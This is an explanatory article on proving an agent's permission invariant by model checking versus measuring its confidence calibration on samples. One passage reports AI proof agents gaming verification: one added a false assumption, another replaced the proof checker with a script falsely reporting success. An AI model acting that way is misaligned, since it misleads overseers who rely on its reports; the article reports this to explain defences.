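# Proving an invariant by enumeration and measuring calibration on sampled data

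## Two kinds of claim about one system

Formal verification and statistical evaluation are two ways of finding out how a computer system behaves. In formal verification, an engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and proves that the model has some property. In statistical evaluation, an engineer runs the system on a set of cases and computes a statistic from the results. Engineers tend to use both on AI agents, which are programs that combine a language model with the ability to take actions such as sending an email or paying a bill. The rules about what an agent may do are ordinary code, which an engineer can model and reason about. The agent's answers come from a learned model, so engineers usually count how often they are right.

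Papers on agents often report the two kinds of result side by side. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, does so for software named Antahkarana. One result concerns a rule that no action goes ahead without a permission token. Another concerns calibration, roughly how closely the software's confidence matches how often it is right.

A much smaller system is enough to show how the two differ. Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions from staff and can also pay invoices. It may pay only while it holds a permission token, a single-use digital pass that a separate program issues after approving the request. With every answer it gives a confidence, a number from 0 to 1. The company makes two claims about it:

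- It never acts without permission.
- Answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

We call these the permission claim and the calibration claim. They are about quite different objects, though both look like general statements about one program's behaviour, and a report could easily put them in one table with a tick beside each. Seeing the difference takes a few definitions.

### The permission claim

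Reasoning about the permission claim requires a model, usually a transition system. *Lecture 4*, from a University of Washington course on distributed systems, defines a transition system as a set of states S, a subset S₀ of initial states, and a relation → that specifies which states can follow which. A state records everything the model tracks at one moment. For the assistant, it is enough to track what it is doing (idle, asking for permission, or acting) and whether it holds a token. It starts idle with no token, and five kinds of step are possible.

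| Step | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| request | idle, no token | asking, no token |
| refuse | asking, no token | idle, no token |
| grant | asking, no token | asking, token |
| act | asking, token | acting, token |
| finish | acting, token | idle, no token |

This is a crude picture. Soni's tokens expire, and each is good for one particular action only; the toy model leaves that out.

A state is reachable if some sequence of allowed steps leads to it from an initial state. "Acting, token" is reachable, because request, grant and act, in that order, lead there. One such sequence is enough to show that a state is reachable, but showing that a state is unreachable requires ruling out every sequence, and there may be infinitely many, since the assistant can repeat request and refusal any number of times.

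An invariant is a condition that is true in every reachable state. It may fail in unreachable states. If P is the set of states where the condition holds and Reach(T) is the set of reachable states of the system T, then P is an invariant when Reach(T) ⊆ P. For the assistant, the condition is "if it is acting, it holds a token". Two items, one with three possible values and the other with two, give six combinations. Only the combination in which the assistant is acting without a token breaks the condition. The permission claim is therefore that no sequence of steps, however long, ends in that combination.

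The claim is an invariant only because the token stays in the state until the action is over, which makes a violation visible in a single snapshot. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), a standard textbook, gives the example of a cash machine that must pay out only after the customer has entered a correct PIN. As the book models it, this requirement is not an invariant, because a snapshot of the machine paying out looks the same whether or not a correct PIN came earlier. Checking the requirement means looking at the whole history. The assistant would have the same problem if its state recorded only whether it was idle, asking or acting, or if the approving program cancelled the token just before the payment went through.

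This distinction is easy to miss in ordinary English. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, a tutorial page on the specification language TLA+, gives two readings of the sentence "there is at least one server that's always online." The first is that at every moment some server is online, which is an invariant. The second is that one particular server stays online throughout. No single state can violate the second reading, because a server that is offline in that state might not be the particular one. Likewise, anyone who wants to check "it never acts without permission" must first decide what condition on a single state the sentence stands for.

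### The calibration claim

The calibration claim is about answers, and in current research the language model often writes out its confidence in them. A prompt in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) instructs a model to reason through a question, answer it, and give the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the answer is correct. In the prompt's sample reply, the statement that the Sahara is the world's largest desert is marked false, with confidence 0.85.

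Each such case gets a label y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Sahara answer gets a 1, because Antarctica is a larger desert. The confidence is written v, so each case becomes a pair (v, y), here (0.85, 1).

"Right 80% of the time" also needs a population of cases for the 80% to be a share of. The input distribution supplies it: it fixes which questions reach the assistant and how often. Together with the labels it determines how often each pair (v, y) comes up, and *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) makes exactly this move, from a distribution over inputs and labels to the distribution it induces over predictions and labels. Call this last distribution D. Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, then define calibration by the condition

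E[y | v = t] = t for all t in [0, 1],

where the average E runs over pairs drawn from D. In words: take only the cases with confidence t and average their labels. Since every label is 0 or 1, the average is just the share of right answers, and it has to equal t. The company's claim is the instance t = 0.8. An assistant that is calibrated in the full sense satisfies the condition at every confidence it gives.

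Whether an assistant meets this definition depends on the questions as well as the assistant. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines perfect calibration "under the distribution", so a change in the questions can make the claim false even if the assistant does not change. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the definition refers to the distribution, but in practice the person checking has only a finite sample from it. A sample is a list of cases, (v₁, y₁) up to (vₙ, yₙ), usually assumed to be independent draws from D.

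The confidence on each question can't be compared with the true probability that the answer is right because, as Gopalan and Hu explain, the data contain only the outcome, never the true probability. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, the data show only whether it rained. Calibration instead pools the days and requires rain on 60% of those that received a 60% forecast. Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated while one gives 60% and the other 30% for the same day, because each has pooled that day with a different set of days. An 80% confidence therefore gives the user information about the group of answers that received it, but much less about any single answer.

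Neither claim implies that the assistant is any good. An assistant that never acts satisfies the permission claim. Similarly, Baier and Katoen note that an algorithm satisfies mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never use a shared resource at once, if it never lets any process use the resource. An assistant that is right on 80% of all questions and puts 0.8 beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the number doesn't help distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also describes this limitation.

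### What would refute each claim

One reachable bad state refutes the permission claim, no matter how many other payments are properly authorised. Suppose a programmer adds a sixth kind of step, from "asking, no token" straight to "acting, no token". The assistant can now request and then act, reaching the forbidden combination in two steps. That path is a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks the condition. Baier and Katoen recommend reporting the whole path, not only the bad state at its end, because the path shows how the violation happens.

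A single wrong answer does not refute the calibration claim. If the claim is true, about one in five of the answers the assistant gives with 80% confidence will be wrong. Even ten wrong answers in a row at that confidence would not contradict the claim, because the probability of such a run is tiny but not zero. If the cases are independent, it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Ten wrong answers in a row would convince most people that something was wrong, and statisticians call this reasoning Cournot's principle. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) describes a version in which the analyst specifies an event in advance and α is the probability that the hypothesis under test gives it. If the event happens, it counts as evidence against the hypothesis. The smaller α is, the stronger the evidence, so 1/α serves as a score. For the event "the next answer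 is wrong", α is 0.2 and the score is 5, which is very weak evidence. For "at most 10 of the next 20 answers are right", α is about 0.0026 and the score is roughly 385. The event has to be chosen in advance because something improbable happens in any long series, and a critic who chooses afterwards can always find it.

So the calibration claim can be tested, but only on many answers taken together. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) gives the example of many independent events, each with probability 40%. Some statements about the whole series are then nearly certain to be true, and an observer can check them. Unlike the permission claim, the calibration claim can also be weakened by a run of successes. If it is true, the chance that the next 20 answers are all right is about 0.012, so a perfect run would count somewhat against it, and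 the assistant may be more accurate than its stated confidence.

The one exception is answers given with a confidence of exactly 1. The condition requires all of them to be correct, so a single wrong answer refutes it.

### "Verified", "tested" and "machine-checked"

It would be convenient if the words in a paper showed which kind of claim its evidence supports. Often they don't.

In formal methods, verifying a system means proving that a model of it has a stated property. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an "automated verifier" instead compares a model's answer with the known correct answer and outputs 1 or 0. This output doesn't prove anything about the model. It is the label y for one case, and calibration is calculated from such labels. "Verifiable" has the same sense in "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a training method that uses this label as the reward. A reader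 who comes from formal methods could easily think "verified answers" means much more than answers that matched a key.

"Tested" usually means that somebody ran the system on some inputs and looked at the results, without specifying how many inputs there were or who chose them. Hu and colleagues use the word more precisely. Their calibration tester takes a sample and returns "yes" or "no", and the definition allows it to be wrong up to a third of the time, so a yes-or-no output does not imply a proof.

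"Machine-checked" is probably the most ambiguous of the three terms. Many readers will think it means that a computer checked every step of a proof or every state of a model. In Soni's paper, a "machine-checkable" suite is code that runs automatically and returns pass or fail, whether it checks every case or only a sample. Soni applies "machine-checked" both to the token rule, which a program checks in the reachable states of a small model, and to a group of properties that programs check partly on sampled inputs. Soni explains the difference and describes the calibration result as measured, not proved, but the term itself doesn't distinguish the two kinds of check.

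Two programs could check the company's assistant. One goes through the states of the model and prints "pass" if none is "acting, no token". The other collects 100 answers given with 80% confidence and prints "pass" if between 75 and 85 of them are right. The outputs look identical, but rerunning the state check on the same model will give the same result, while the answer check, run on fresh questions, will fail a perfectly calibrated assistant about one time in six by chance. It is safer to say "proved" for what follows logically from a stated model and its assumptions, and "measured" for what someone has computed from observed cases, which carries sampling error.

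A user who relies on the assistant gets a different assurance from each result. If the model matches the software, a proof of the permission claim covers every payment, including any that a fraudster has worked to bring about. A measured calibration figure covers answers only in aggregate, on questions like those in the sample, so it is of very little use to someone who stakes a great deal on one unusual question.

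## How enumeration proves an invariant

The permission claim covers infinitely many sequences of steps, but a program can still check it completely. This is possible because the assistant has only a few states, and what can happen next depends only on the current state. Engineers call this model checking, and they call the program a model checker.

A slightly more detailed model of the assistant shows the method better. It has three variables:

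- request, which is none, pending, allowed or refused
- token, which is 1 if the assistant holds a token and 0 if it doesn't
- acted, which is 1 if the assistant has made a payment on the current request and 0 if it hasn't

There are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The assistant starts in (none, 0, 0), and five kinds of step are possible.

| Step | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| submit | request is none | request becomes pending |
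| allow | request is pending | request becomes allowed, token becomes 1 |
| refuse | request is pending | request becomes refused |
| act | token is 1 | token becomes 0, acted becomes 1 |
| reset | request is refused, or acted is 1 | all three variables return to their starting values |

The action now uses up the token immediately, so the earlier condition, "if it is acting, it holds a token", would fail at every legitimate payment. The request variable records the approval instead, and the condition becomes "if acted is 1, request is allowed". Six of the 16 combinations break this condition, because acted is 1 and request has one of its three other values, with or without a token. The permission claim is that none of the six is reachable.

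### The search, step by step

TLC is a model checker for the specification language TLA+. Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999), in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, describe how it works. TLC keeps a set of all the states it has found so far, called "seen", and a queue of the states whose successors it has not yet worked out. In outline, the search goes as follows:

1. Check the invariant in each starting state, and put the state in both the set and the queue.
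2. Take the state at the front of the queue.
3. Work out every state that can follow it in one step.
4. Ignore those already in the set. Check the invariant in each of the others. If it fails, stop and report the violation. Otherwise add the state to the set and to the back of the queue.
5. If the queue is empty, stop and report that the invariant holds. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The search adds new states to the back of the queue, so it processes every state one step from the start before any state two steps away, and so on. This is called breadth-first search. For the assistant, it takes five rounds.

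| Round | State taken | States that can follow | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none, 0, 0) | (pending, 0, 0) | (pending, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (pending, 0, 0) | (allowed, 1, 0) and (refused, 0, 0) | (allowed, 1, 0), (refused, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (allowed, 1, 0) | (allowed, 0, 1) | (refused, 0, 0), (allowed, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (refused, 0, 0) | (none, 0, 0), already seen | (allowed, 0, 1) |
| 5 | (allowed, 0, 1) | (none, 0, 0), already seen | empty |

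The search finds five reachable states. acted equals 1 only in (allowed, 0, 1), where the request is allowed, so the invariant holds in all five. The search never reaches the other 11 combinations, which include all six that violate the invariant. Without the set of visited states, the search would follow the loop from "none" to "refused" and back forever. *Fingerprint collision probability* (2019), a thread on the TLA+ mailing list, gives this as the reason TLC keeps such a set.

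### Why an empty queue is a proof

When the queue is empty, the set contains every reachable state. The proof is by induction on the number of steps it takes to reach a state. The states reachable in zero steps are the starting states, and the search puts all of them in the set at the beginning. Now suppose the set contains every state reachable in n steps, and let t be any state reachable in n + 1. Then t directly follows some state s that is reachable in n steps, and s is in the set by assumption. Every state that enters the set also enters the queue, and the queue is now empty, so the search took s out and worked out every state that can follow it, including t. It then added t to the set unless t was already there. So the set contains every state reachable in n + 1 steps, and by induction every reachable state. The search checked the invariant in each state before adding it, so the invariant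 holds in all of them.

The search must also end, because a state enters the queue at most once and there are only 16 combinations.

TLC reports how many states it generated, how many were distinct and how many are left on the queue. For the assistant these numbers would be 7, 5 and 0, because the search generates the starting state and six successors, two of which are repeats. The result is a proof because no states are left on the queue. *Pramana* (2026), which specifies a protocol for checking the claims that AI agents make, reports these figures for three small models. The largest search generated 47,689 states, of which 31,617 were distinct, and left none on the queue.

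### Why the first violation has a shortest path

The programmer's extra step from earlier lets the assistant act while a request is pending. With that step added, round 1 is unchanged, but in round 2 (pending, 0, 0) has a third successor, (pending, 0, 1), in which the assistant has acted and the request is not allowed. The search stops there. TLC stores a pointer from each state to the one it came from, so it can follow these back and report the whole path, which is submit followed by act.

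The search finds a shortest path to a violation because it takes states from the queue in order of their distance from the start. When it finds a bad state k steps away, it has already checked every state fewer than k steps away, and it would have stopped earlier if one of those had been bad. Short counterexamples are useful because every step in them matters to the failure. Yu and colleagues note that TLC guarantees the shortest path only when it runs a single worker thread. With several threads, the path still shows a real violation but might be longer than necessary.

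### Size limits

The assistant's model is finite because each variable has only a few values. Many designs are not, and Yu and colleagues give the example of a system with any number of processors, each with a message queue that can grow to any length. To check such a system, an engineer has to choose limits, such as three processors and at most three messages in each queue. They say TLC checks a state that exceeds the message limit but doesn't add it to the search queue. The induction above fails for such a state because TLC never generates the states that follow it. The result therefore covers only what can happen without exceeding the limit.

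In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model design protocols for groups of AI agents that work at the same time, share resources and send each other messages. TLC searched each protocol for faults, and the language model used the counterexamples to repair it. Across 48 tasks with three to seven agents each, 30 protocols passed at the first attempt and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. The final protocol models had between 30 and 7.7 million distinct states, and each search took less than a minute.

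By default, a message queue in these models could hold three messages. This limit was itself an invariant, so TLC reported a violation if any sequence of steps made a queue longer. A protocol that passes therefore never needs a longer queue, and the limit does not cause the check to miss any of its behavior. However, the check covers only the number of agents in the model, so a result for seven agents does not prove the invariant for eight.

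Raising the limits to match the real system is usually impractical because the number of states grows too fast, a problem known as state explosion. Suppose the company's assistant handles several requests at once, each with its own three variables. Each request can be in any of five states regardless of the others, so n requests have 5ⁿ reachable states. That is 25 for two requests, about 9.8 million for ten, and about 95 trillion for twenty.

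In papers on agents, the search quickly becomes too large to finish. *Pramana* describes a larger search, with three claims, two agents and two verifiers, that checked 166 million distinct states without finding a violation before the computing power ran out. States remained in the queue, so the result does not prove the invariants, only that no violation lies within the number of steps the search had fully covered.

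*Token Coherence* (2026), which studies agents that share a document, reports a search of about 2,400 states with three agents. Its author thinks three agents are enough to expose the relevant problems and believes the invariants also hold for ten, but adds, "I have not verified it and will not claim it."

Many design errors show up in small models, which is the main argument for checking such models, but not all errors have to. For example, if a program that approves payments numbers its tokens from 0 to 9 and then starts again, two tokens must share a number once eleven are in use, and a payment could go through on the wrong approval. A search limited to three requests would never find this error.

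### Fingerprint collisions

The proof, as TLC carries it out, also has a small gap. The states of a real system can take up a lot of memory, so the seen set holds only a 64-bit fingerprint of each state, which is a number computed from that state. Two different states can have the same fingerprint by chance. TLC then treats the second as already seen, and neither checks it nor computes the states that follow from it. It could miss a violation in that state or in others reachable only through it.

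If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance that at least two of N states share one is about N²/2⁶⁵. For 7.7 million states that is between one and two in a million, and for 166 million it is about one in 1,300. TLC prints its own estimate, which it calculates slightly differently. *UFO3* (2025), which describes a system where AI agents split a job across several devices, reports an estimate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹ for a search of 7,168 states.

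A successful TLC run therefore proves the invariant unless a fingerprint collision hid a state. The chance of this is very small, and an engineer can reduce it further by rerunning the search with a different fingerprint function. Unlike the sampling error in a calibration figure, this uncertainty comes from how the checker stores states, not from which cases someone tried. A checker for the assistant's five states could avoid it by storing them in full.

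### Removing the size limit by induction

Enumeration has to start again for every new size. A different kind of proof covers all sizes at once, but it requires finding an inductive invariant. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a set of proof tasks for AI agents, describes the two things to prove: the condition holds in every starting state, and if it holds before a step, it holds after the step. The condition then holds in every reachable state, so there is no need to list them.

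The assistant's condition, "if acted is 1, request is allowed", is an invariant but not an inductive one. It is true in the state (pending, 1, 0) because the assistant hasn't acted. But the act step requires only a token, so the next state can be (pending, 0, 1), where the condition is false. The state (pending, 1, 0) is unreachable, but we would have to prove that before using it in the proof.

The solution is to prove more. Add a second condition, "if token is 1, request is allowed", and consider the two together. Both hold at the start, when token and acted are 0. Each kind of step then preserves them:

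- Submit and refuse begin from a request that is not allowed. The two conditions therefore guarantee that token and acted are both 0, and neither step changes them.
- Allow makes the request allowed, so both conditions hold afterwards.
- Act needs a token, so by the second condition the request is already allowed, and it stays allowed.
- Reset returns everything to the starting state.

Seven combinations satisfy both conditions, although only five are reachable. The extra two do no harm. Each step changes one request and leaves the others alone, so the same four checks are enough for any number of requests. The result still depends on the model being right.

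Cheng and colleagues give a more realistic example from Raft, a protocol in which a group of servers elects a leader. They want to prove that no two servers lead in the same term. That property is not inductive either, so the proof uses the stronger condition that every leader has votes from a quorum (typically a majority) and no server votes for two candidates in one term. Any two quorums share at least one server, so if one term had two leaders, that server would have voted for both, which the condition rules out.

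Finding the stronger condition and proving it for every step is difficult. Yu and colleagues mention a proof for one hardware protocol that took two person-years and about 6,000 lines. AI agents have made this work easier but not yet routine. The best model that Cheng and colleagues tested proved 31 of 70 properties. The two methods also work well together, since an agent in their experiments can propose an invariant, run TLC on a small model to look for a counterexample, and try to prove the invariant only if TLC finds none.

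### From the model to the software

Both methods prove something about a model, but the company pays its invoices with software, which may behave differently. Xia and colleagues measured how often agents got stuck even when their protocols had been verified. They put each protocol into the agents' prompts and ran the agents under a monitor that blocked any message or lock the protocol didn't include, but did not enforce the order of the steps. With GPT-5-mini, a small language model, 8.8% of 432 runs still ended in deadlock, where agents wait for each other forever, or livelock, where they stay busy but make no progress. TLC had ruled out deadlock in the models but had not checked for livelock.

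The verification was still worth doing. In a separate comparison under the same monitor, the rate was 14.1% for protocols that had passed TLC and 31.1% for versions that had not. But the 14.1% rate was measured on running agents and could not have been found by searching the models.

Xia and colleagues represent each of the language model's decisions as a free choice, and TLC explores every branch, even one that the language model would almost never take. The model of the assistant treats "allow" and "refuse" the same way. This helps the permission claim, because the proof then holds however the approving program makes its decisions, but that includes terrible decisions. If the approving program allows a forged invoice, the assistant pays it and the invariant still holds. The model of the assistant leaves out its answers and the confidence it gives with them.

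Readers often have to trust that a model matches the code it describes. Project Ghost's *Mechanical verification (TLA+)* (2026), a documentation page for a small software project, acknowledges that one reviewer compared the two by reading them, and that the search used smaller settings than the software does in production.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for faults that remain after a successful proof. It examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. For each system, a computer had checked a proof about the actual implementation, which is a much stronger result than a search of a small model. Reading and testing the code revealed 16 bugs.

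| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification, which states what the system should do | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. Verdi discarded its old saved copy before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. Chapar accepted duplicate network packets and applied the same update twice. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could cause an incorrect program to pass.

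It is just as important that Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs. They spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for these bugs, which are common in similar unverified systems. So the proofs seem to have ruled out the bugs they were meant to rule out, and the faults lay in the proofs' assumptions. Three research prototypes are a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge, but the pattern is plausible. It suggests that the company should first check the code around the permission rule. If a payment request times out and a network library automatically resends it, one token could pay the same invoice twice, even though the model shows a single act step.

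### Checks that cannot fail

A search can also pass because the property it checks cannot fail. One invariant in *UFO3* is that the tasks in a job never depend on each other in a circle. In the model, the function that should detect circles is a placeholder that always returns "true", so the invariant holds in all 7,168 states no matter how the tasks are arranged. *UFO3* discloses the placeholder but still counts this invariant among those that the search meaningfully exercises. Fonseca and colleagues found a similar mistake in a test program for Chapar, where an assertion was always true because it repeated a condition the program had just checked.

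AI agents that write proofs have created new versions of this problem. In runs that Cheng and colleagues observed, one agent added a false assumption, which makes any statement provable. Another replaced the proof checker with a short script that printed that all 214 parts of the proof had succeeded. The researchers now run the final check in a fresh environment with the original files and reject any proof that adds assumptions.

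The usual way to guard against a check that cannot fail is to break the model on purpose. For every invariant the checker covers, Soni tests a variant of the model that allows the forbidden step, and the test suite fails unless the checker catches it. Two examples of such broken models are the one in which the assistant can act while a request is pending and one in which a refusal also issues a token. In the second, the checker should find a violation after three steps: submit, refuse, act.

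A broken model that passes can be even more informative, because it can reveal a gap in the invariant. Suppose acting no longer spends the token. The assistant can now pay twice on one approval, which a single-use token should prevent, but the search finds no violation. The checker is working properly, since the invariant only requires that the request be allowed whenever acted is 1, and it still is. To rule out paying twice, the company would have to let acted count payments and add the condition that it never exceeds 1.

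Fonseca and colleagues found the same kind of omission in IronFleet. They changed seven lines of code to turn off its detection of duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification did not cover duplicates, and added a comment to the code saying so.

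## Why listing the reachable states cannot establish calibration

The model in the previous section leaves out the assistant's answers, so searching it can't settle the calibration claim. Suppose the assistant uses only two confidence scores, 0.9 and 0.6, and an engineer adds a variable to the model that holds the score of the latest answer. A search would then visit every score the assistant can give, but it still couldn't show whether the scores are calibrated. A faster computer or a more detailed model wouldn't help.

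### Two worlds with the same states

Two possible worlds, A and B, differ only in the share of right answers. In both, the company runs the same assistant and staff ask the same questions.

| Score | Share of answers | Right in world A | Right in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 60% | 60% |

In world B the company has recently changed its expense rules, and the assistant still quotes the old ones. It writes the same words with the same scores as in world A, but more of its answers are wrong.

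The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For each score, take the gap between the score and the share of right answers, then average the gaps, weighting each by how often its score occurs. With v for the score and y for the label, the definition in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* becomes

ECE = E[ |E[y | v] − v| ].

In world A both gaps are zero, so the ECE is 0 and the assistant is calibrated. In world B the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1, so the assistant is miscalibrated.

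Any procedure whose only input is the transition system receives the same input in both worlds, so it gives the same verdict in both. A verdict of "calibrated" is wrong in B, and a verdict of "not calibrated" is wrong in A. This holds for enumeration, proof by induction and any future method that uses only that input. The permission claim doesn't have this problem, because its truth depends only on which steps are possible, and the transition system specifies those.

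Adding the label to the state, as a variable for whether the answer is right, does not solve the problem. There are then four combinations of score and label, and all four are reachable in both worlds because answers with either score are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The two enlarged models are again identical. The list of reachable states shows that a wrong answer with a score of 0.9 can happen, but not whether it happens 10% or 30% of the time.

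The enlarged model can be used to prove calibration at scores of 0 and 1. Calibration at 1 requires every answer with that score to be right, so "if the score is 1, the answer is right" is an ordinary invariant, and proving it proves calibration at that score. An engineer might be able to prove this for an assistant that adds up invoices, because the model can contain the correct total. Similarly, calibration at 0 requires every answer with that score to be wrong. At any score in between, calibration requires some right answers and some wrong ones, so no single state can violate it.

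A more detailed model of the assistant would not establish calibration either. A language model is a program with a finite number of possible inputs up to any fixed length, so in principle someone could list every input with the answer and score it produces. That table would describe the assistant completely, but it would be the same in worlds A and B, because the company's expense rules are not part of the assistant. In practice nobody attempts this. Soni leaves the learned scoring function out of the enumerated model and states that the proof doesn't cover it.

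### The same states in a different mix

Suppose the company does know how accurate the assistant is on each type of question. That is still not enough. Say the assistant gives a score of 0.8 to two types: questions about office procedures, which it always gets right, and questions about tax, which it gets right 60% of the time. If staff ask equal numbers of each, the share of right answers is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8,

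and the score is calibrated. Near the tax deadline, staff ask about office procedures only 20% of the time. The share of right answers falls to

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68,

which leaves a gap of 0.12. Both types of question were possible before and both are possible now, so the change adds no state to the model and removes none. The assistant's accuracy on each type is also unchanged. In general, if w is the share of questions about office procedures, the share of right answers is 0.6 + 0.4w, and this equals 0.8 only when w is exactly one half.

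Changing the mix can't affect the permission claim, which covers every sequence of steps. Rare failures also matter much less for calibration. If one answer in ten million turns from right to wrong, the ECE changes by at most one ten-millionth.

To be calibrated for every mix of questions, an assistant must give each type of question a score equal to its accuracy on that type. For example, if staff ask only about tax for a month and the assistant gets 60% of the answers right, its score on tax questions must be 0.6. An assistant that meets this condition for every type stays calibrated whatever staff ask, because types with the same score also have the same accuracy.

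Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, describe two extreme cases of a perfectly calibrated predictor. One gives each input its exact probability, and the other gives every input the overall average. Unlike the average, the exact probabilities don't depend on the mix of inputs, but nobody can estimate them from data without making assumptions. Even the average can only be approximated from a finite sample, so Gupta and colleagues conclude that perfect calibration is impossible in practice and aim for approximate calibration with a stated chance of failure. Other researchers seek different guarantees, such as those conformal prediction gives about sets of possible answers.

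An assistant with the exact probabilities would still have the earlier problem. Its accuracy on tax questions depends on tax law as well as on the assistant, so it can change when the law does.

### A condition on all the answers together

The model lacks labels and frequencies, and calibration also differs from the permission condition in logical form. A checker can check the permission condition one state at a time, but it can't check calibration that way, because a single wrong answer with a score of 0.8 doesn't refute the claim that the scores are calibrated.

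Computer security has many requirements of this kind, and Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a general theory of them in *Hyperproperties*. They represent a system as a set T of executions, each an infinite sequence of states. A trace property is a set P of acceptable executions, and the system satisfies it when T ⊆ P, so each execution passes or fails independently. One of their examples is access control, which requires every operation to be within the rights of whoever requested it. The permission claim is also a trace property.

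A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable systems, and T satisfies it when T ∈ H, so the executions pass or fail as a group. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a contract that requires a mean response time of at most one second over all executions. A system with four executions, with response times of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 2 seconds, has a mean of 0.875 seconds and complies. Without the two fastest executions, the mean rises to 1.3 seconds and the system breaks the contract, even though the slow execution hasn't changed.

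Engineers often develop a design by removing some of the things it can do. If T ⊆ P, every subset of T is also contained in P, so trace properties still hold after the change, but hyperproperties may not. Suppose the company stops the assistant from answering questions about office procedures, because the staff handbook already covers them. Everything the assistant can still do was possible before, so the permission claim needs no new proof. But only tax questions now receive a score of 0.8, and the assistant gets 60% of them right, so the restriction has made it worse calibrated.

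Hyperproperties can also be hard to refute. In *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*, an essay for programmers, Wayne compares a limit on the maximum response time with a limit on the average. A single slow response breaks the first limit but does not prove that the second is broken, because it may be an outlier. Clarkson and Schneider make the point more formally. However slow the responses in a finite set of observations, some system can produce them all and still have a low enough mean, because it also has an execution with many quick responses. Similarly, the ten wrong answers in a row did not contradict the calibration claim.

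Some hyperproperties are easier to check because a few executions are enough to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if k executions are always enough. An engineer can check one by modelling k copies of the system side by side and proving an ordinary invariant of the combined model. This method, called self-composition, is useful in TLA+, which can't express hyperproperties directly. Wayne uses it to compare two runs of a small program, and *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends it to a larger class that includes requirements outside k-safety. The company could use two copies of its model to prove that a question gets the same score whoever asks it, since two runs with different scores would be a counterexample. It couldn't prove calibration this way, because no fixed number of answers is guaranteed to expose a miscalibrated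 assistant.

Calibration is not a hyperproperty, because it depends on how often each execution occurs. Even a checker powerful enough to verify hyperproperties therefore could not establish it. Clarkson and Schneider's formula takes the mean over the set of response times that occur. A set contains each value once, so a response time that occurs a million times counts no more than one that occurs once. Likewise, worlds A and B have the same set of possible executions, even with the labels included, so they satisfy exactly the same hyperproperties.

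Calibration becomes a hyperproperty only when somebody has found out the probabilities and written them into the model. Clarkson and Schneider show how to include them for a system with a function p(s, s′), the probability of moving from state s to state s′. Each state can record the probabilities of the steps that leave it. Worlds A and B then have different models, and a checker can tell them apart.

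### What a checker can prove about scores

Many useful conditions on scores do apply to each state separately. Antahkarana, the software that Soni describes, can keep several candidate answers with a weight for each, then either settles on one or abstains. Soni's conditions require, among other things, that the weights form a probability distribution and that the software abstain whenever its confidence is below a fixed floor. Soni checks this group of conditions partly on sampled inputs, but enumeration could prove these two in a small finite model.

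The first condition, that the weights sum to 1, is little evidence of calibration, because a program can make any list of positive weights meet it by dividing each by the total. Suppose an assistant answers every yes-or-no question by giving a weight of 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no". The weights always sum to 1, but if "yes" is right only half the time, the gap between score and accuracy is 0.4. An assistant's scores for its chosen answers can also match its accuracy when the weights don't sum to 1. For example, it could give its chosen answer 0.8 and the runner-up 0.4, and still be right in exactly 80% of its chosen answers.

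The floor removes the assistant's lowest-scoring answers. With a floor of 0.7, the assistant in worlds A and B abstains on every question that would have received 0.6, and the invariant "if the assistant answers, the score is at least 0.7" holds in both worlds.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of given answers that are right, before the floor | 75% | 65% |
| Share of given answers that are right, after the floor | 90% | 70% |
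| ECE before the floor | 0 | 0.1 |
| ECE after the floor | 0 | 0.2 |

In world B the floor doubles the ECE, because the answers it removes were the calibrated ones. The company may still want the floor, since accuracy improves in both worlds. But a manager who expects one error in ten from answers marked 0.9 will get three in ten in world B, and the proof of the invariant does not show this.

A floor can reduce ECE as well as raise it. On a benchmark scenario that Soni reports, the software's ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.29 when it applied its rules for settling on an answer or abstaining. But an ECE of 0.29 still means that scores and accuracy differ by 29 percentage points on average, even though the software's weights form a proper distribution and its floor works as intended.

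### A finite list with every answer marked

Calibration can be proved exactly when someone supplies the missing information, most simply as a complete list. Suppose the assistant will answer only 200 standard questions, always gives the same answer to each, and an expert has marked every answer. It gives 100 of the answers a score of 0.9, and 90 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.6, and 60 are right. If every question counts equally, the ECE is exactly 0.

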